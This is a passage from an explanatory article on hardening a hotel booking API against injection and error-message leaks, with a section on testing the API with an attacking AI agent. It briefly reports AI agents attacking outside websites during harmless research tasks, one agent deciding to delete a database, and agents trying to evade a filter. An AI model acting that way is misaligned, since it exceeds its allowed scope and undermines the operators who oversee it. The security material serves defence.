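### Limiting what a missed flaw can reach

Requiring a login limits who can use a flaw and ties their requests to an account. Lilli's vulnerable endpoint didn't require one, according to CodeWall. But the July flaw at AWS was serious even though using it required a login, and in the PostgreSQL tool a legitimate user could unknowingly carry the attacker's text past the login. Harbour Rooms also can't require a login for its search endpoint, because people look at rooms before they create an account.

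A company can't put a login on an endpoint it has forgotten. Chandramouli and Butcher describe "shadow" APIs, which teams build for debugging or testing and which often bypass security review, and "zombie" APIs, which newer systems have replaced but nobody has switched off. They recommend an inventory that records each API's specification, owner and live traffic. Recording the owner helps during an attack, when somebody has to decide within minutes whether to switch an endpoint off. The company should also compare the inventory with what is running, because one compiled only from documentation will miss undocumented endpoints.

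The most dependable limit is set in the database, by giving each service its own account with only the rights it needs. Checks elsewhere are weaker, as AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) shows. A tool for connecting AI assistants to MySQL had a read-only mode that inspected each statement before passing it on, but some statements could bypass the inspection. AWS calls that mode "a best-effort safeguard" and says the effective boundary is the permissions of the database user. If that user has no right to write, a statement that bypasses the inspection still can't change anything.

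Harbour Rooms might divide the rights like this:

| Endpoint | Login | Rights of its database account | What an injection could still reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room search | None | Read room names, cities and prices | Data that is already public |
| Search history | Customer | Add rows to one table | False entries in that table |
| Booking | Customer | Read rooms, read and add bookings | Other guests' bookings |
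| Staff reports | Staff, with a second factor | Read bookings and guests | Nearly all customer data |

The search endpoint, which anyone can attack, now exposes very little even if its query has a flaw. The booking endpoint is harder to contain because ordinary database rights cover whole tables or columns, and every guest's booking is in the same table. Some databases can also restrict access to individual rows, which would help here but gives the company more rules to maintain. The division only works if the accounts are separate. Many applications use a single powerful account for everything because it is simpler to set up, so an injection in the search box has the same rights as the staff reports.

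All of these checks need to fail safely. AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026) describes a server that let AI assistants run cloud commands and loaded the data for its security policy at startup. If loading failed, the server kept running and skipped the policy check on every request until somebody restarted it. If Harbour Rooms' server can't load its list of permitted columns, it should refuse to sort the results.

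### An error for the client and a record for the company

If a travel app developer misspells "city" as "citty" in a search request, the flawed version of the Harbour Rooms server copies the misspelled field name into its SQL, and the database returns an error. The repaired server first checks the name against its list of valid field names.

| Part of the reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 500, a fault in the server | 400, a fault in the request |
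| Stable code | None | "unknown-field" |
| Message | The database's own text: no column "citty" in table "rooms_live", with part of the query | "This search accepts city, arrival, departure and guests." |
| Software details | Database version, file path and line number | None |
| Reference | None | 8F2K-41QD |

The new reply is more helpful to the developer than the old one, and it contains only information that is in the public documentation. Harbour Rooms records the time, the endpoint, the client's account and the field name the client sent in a private log under the same reference. If the database fails, the log also holds the query and the full error, while the client gets the code "internal-error" and a reference to quote to the support team.

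*Problem Details for HTTP APIs* (RFC 9457; Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal, 2023) defines a standard format for such replies. It includes a "type" that programs can use to identify the kind of problem, a short "title", a "detail" about the particular case and an "instance" that can serve as the reference. Programs shouldn't extract information from the wording of the detail, so a company can reword it without breaking its customers' software.

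The problem details format doesn't make a reply safe, because a server can still put a database error in the "detail" field. Nottingham and colleagues say that problem details "are not a debugging tool for the underlying implementation" and should describe the interface instead. One of their examples is a message that a colour must be green, red or blue, which is specific but reveals nothing about the database. A good test of an error message is whether Harbour Rooms would print it in its public documentation.

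MITRE's *CWE-209*, the entry on error messages that leak information in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends including only the minimum detail that is useful to the intended audience "and no one else". It also warns against inconsistent messages, such as those that reveal whether a user account exists. For the same reason, Chandramouli and Butcher recommend using one status code both for records that don't exist and for records the caller may not see. They also recommend that a server check who the caller is and what they may do before it validates the request. Otherwise, a stranger could send a malformed cancellation to Harbour Rooms and learn the endpoint's fields from the validation errors, when they only need to know that cancelling requires a login.

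Many leaks come from error messages that the company's developers didn't write. MITRE distinguishes messages that a program generates itself from those that the programming language, web server or other surrounding software generates. A company therefore needs a catch-all handler that replaces any unexpected error message with the generic reply, and it needs to test that handler too. According to GCVE's *CWE-209 Generation of Error Message Containing Sensitive Information*, the catch-all handler in the download manager pyLoad sent the client the full Python trace of any unexpected error, and a visitor could reliably cause one without logging in.

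The private log becomes a target once it holds the details. MITRE advises companies to consider what would happen if attackers read it, and never to store passwords in it. The references should be random, since a stranger could use consecutive numbers to work out how many errors the service produces. Somebody also has to act on the log. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) says that excellent logging without alerts has minimal value for identifying incidents. Harbour Rooms could set an alert for any SQL syntax error on the live service, because a repaired query should almost never produce one.

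### How one debug page exposed a company's staff

OWASP's 2025 list also has a new category for mishandled errors and other abnormal conditions, including checks that fail open like the one at AWS. Misconfiguration rose from fifth place to second. Both mistakes contributed to the SRLabs case, in which an error page from another company's AI assistant exposed an administrator's password.

The assistant ran on Django, a popular toolkit for building websites in Python, with its debug mode left on. When an error occurs, this mode shows the chain of function calls that led to it, the values the program held at each step, and the settings the program received from its environment. Rehme and colleagues found the server's address in a script that the assistant's web page loads and sent the server one malformed request without logging in.

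| What happened next | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The malformed request produced a debug page | Debug mode off, or a login on the endpoint |
| The page showed the administrator's name and password | Keeping the password out of the program's settings |
| The administration panel accepted them | A second factor, or access only from the company's network |
| The panel displayed employees' live login tokens in plain text | Encrypting the tokens or not displaying them |
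| One token could look up every user in the company's directory | A token limited to its owner's profile |

Switching off debug mode would have been the easiest repair and would have closed this route, but it wouldn't have made the assistant safe. Rehme and colleagues add that the administrator's password was weak enough to find by trying a list of the most common passwords. The panel was Django's standard one, with no limit on login attempts and no second factor. An attacker who received only generic errors might still have guessed the password, and everything below the third row of the table would have followed.

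Django's debug page normally hides the values of settings whose names contain words such as "PASS" or "SECRET". The setting here had a name ending in "PWD", and its value may have appeared because Django's list, like the earlier list of forbidden words, was incomplete.

Outsiders can't check the details because the company is anonymous, but Rehme and colleagues describe familiar mistakes and report that the company has fixed them. MITRE advises never including debugging information in a production release. A company can enforce this by configuring its live server not to start when debug mode is on, so that no one has to remember to turn it off.

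### Obscurity and the needs of developers

Security engineers have long argued that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on keeping its workings secret. They are right when a company makes its error messages generic but leaves the flaw in place. EasyAppointments, an online booking program, had a blind SQL injection flaw in versions up to 1.5.1, according to a summary by OffSeq, and an attacker could run queries through it without direct feedback.

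The objection that hiding error details is only security through obscurity is much weaker against a company that has already repaired its queries. Chandramouli and Butcher agree that obscurity "is no security at all" and still advise making internal details as hard to discover as possible. Some future change will probably introduce a new flaw, and an attacker who can't read the errors will usually need more requests to exploit it, which makes the attack easier to detect. Hiding details isn't always a matter of obscurity, either, since a password in an error message is a breach even if the server has no other flaw.

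The size of the benefit against agents is uncertain, and it would be unwise to count on generic errors for more than delay.

They also don't cover everything an attacker can observe. Suppose Harbour Rooms sends identical replies for another guest's booking and for a booking that doesn't exist, but takes 5 milliseconds longer over the real one because it looks up the owner before refusing. Adding random delays only blurs this. If the delays vary with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, an attacker who averages 800 requests of each kind will see a gap of about two standard errors:

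Standard error of the gap = 50 × √(2 ÷ 800) = 2.5 milliseconds

A better repair is to search for a booking that has this number and belongs to this customer. The server then finds nothing whether the booking doesn't exist or belongs to someone else, and it does nearly the same work. An attacker who can inject a pause has a stronger signal, because they choose how long it lasts. Harbour Rooms can cap how long a query may run, but a search that hits the cap still looks different from one that returns at once, so only removing the injection flaw stops this attack.

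Developers reasonably object to errors that just say "something went wrong". Swagger's *Problem Details (RFC 9457)*, from a company that sells API tools, warns that unclear errors frustrate developers and may drive them to another API. Vague errors may also make agents behave worse, as when the UNCTAD agents tried to evade a filter that apparently didn't exist. An error such as "this search accepts city, arrival, departure and guests" gives a travel assistant less reason to experiment.

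If developers need more detail than the public reply contains, the company can show it to them after they log in. Chandramouli and Butcher suggest marking each field of an error as public or internal, so that the software in front of the API can remove the internal ones before a reply leaves the company. Harbour Rooms could also let the travel app's developer look up a reference and see which part of their request failed. The result should leave out the SQL, because an attacker can register as a developer too. Only Harbour Rooms' engineers need the query and the database's error, and they can get both from the log.

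For day-to-day work, developers can use a test version of the API that holds invented guest records and returns more detailed errors. It shouldn't share passwords or a network with the live service, and its errors shouldn't print the live service's SQL, because an attacker who saw the query could use it to attack that service.

### Testing the repairs with an agent

A company can test its API by having an agent attack a copy of it. The copy needs the same code and settings as the live service, but with invented data, passwords that work nowhere else, and no network access to the outside. Telling the agent to stay inside isn't enough, because agents with harmless research tasks have attacked outside websites, and CodeWall's agent once decided to delete a database during development. Harbour Rooms can authorise an attack on its own copy but not on the payment company that its booking endpoint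 calls, so a simple stand-in should answer those requests.

Such a test can show much more than whether the agent got in. The testers can read the copy's database log, which an outside attacker can't, and check whether any input changed the structure of a query. They replace every value in the logged SQL with a blank and compare the resulting outlines. A repaired search endpoint should produce the same few outlines however strange the requests become. Testers need to explain any new outline, even if the agent received no useful reply and moved on.

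Leaks are just as easy to check. Before the test, testers put unique markers in the copy's table names, file paths and settings, and afterwards they search every reply for them. This would have caught the password on the debug page without anyone reading the page. MITRE notes that automated methods can recognise exposed file paths and error traces but usually can't judge whether a message breaks a business rule. An agent that has read the company's documentation may judge this better, though a person should confirm what it reports.

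The test should also record how many requests the agent sent before the first alert. If the agent found a way in after 30 requests and the alert came after 200, the alert came too late to prevent the attack. Running the same test with full error messages and then with generic ones would show how much the change helped against that agent. The published studies lack this comparison. A separate test can measure how many tries an ordinary agent needs to correct a badly formed booking request using the generic messages. If that number rises sharply, the messages have become too vague.

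### Why a clean result is weak evidence

A test that finds nothing may mean that there is nothing to find or that the agent looked in the wrong place. To tell how good the agent is, the testers can plant known flaws in a second copy and count how many it finds. If d is the share it finds and p was the chance of a flaw before the test, then after a clean result:

P(flaw remains) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

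Suppose p is 20%. A clean test by an agent that finds 70% of planted flaws reduces it to about 7%. But the 70% applies only to flaws like the planted ones. If the agent finds just 10% of flaws in field names, a clean test lowers the chance of such a flaw only from 20% to about 18%. The scanner that CodeWall ran on Lilli missed a flaw of this kind.

Repeating a test with the same agent provides less assurance than it seems to. If an agent fails 100 times in a row, and the runs are independent, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3% per run at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting in. The runs also share the same model and instructions, so if one run doesn't try altering a field name, the others probably won't either. Testing with different models and with people covers a wider range of attacks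 than repeating one agent.

Industry data has the same bias. OWASP says its results are largely limited to what companies can test for automatically, and that new kinds of test can take years to enter the tools. Injection's fall from third place to fifth on OWASP's 2025 list is therefore poor evidence that it has become a minor problem, especially since it still has more published vulnerabilities than any other category. MITRE also says that a program may have more possible error conditions than testers can cover in the time available.

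The copy can also differ from the live service in a setting that affects the result. If the company with the Django assistant had tested a copy with debug mode off, the copy would have passed while the live server kept printing its password. Harbour Rooms should automatically compare the two systems' settings, send the live one a few harmless malformed requests, and check the responses. It should repeat the full test when it adds an endpoint, and again when a much stronger model comes out, because the d measured with an older agent no longer describes the attackers it faces.
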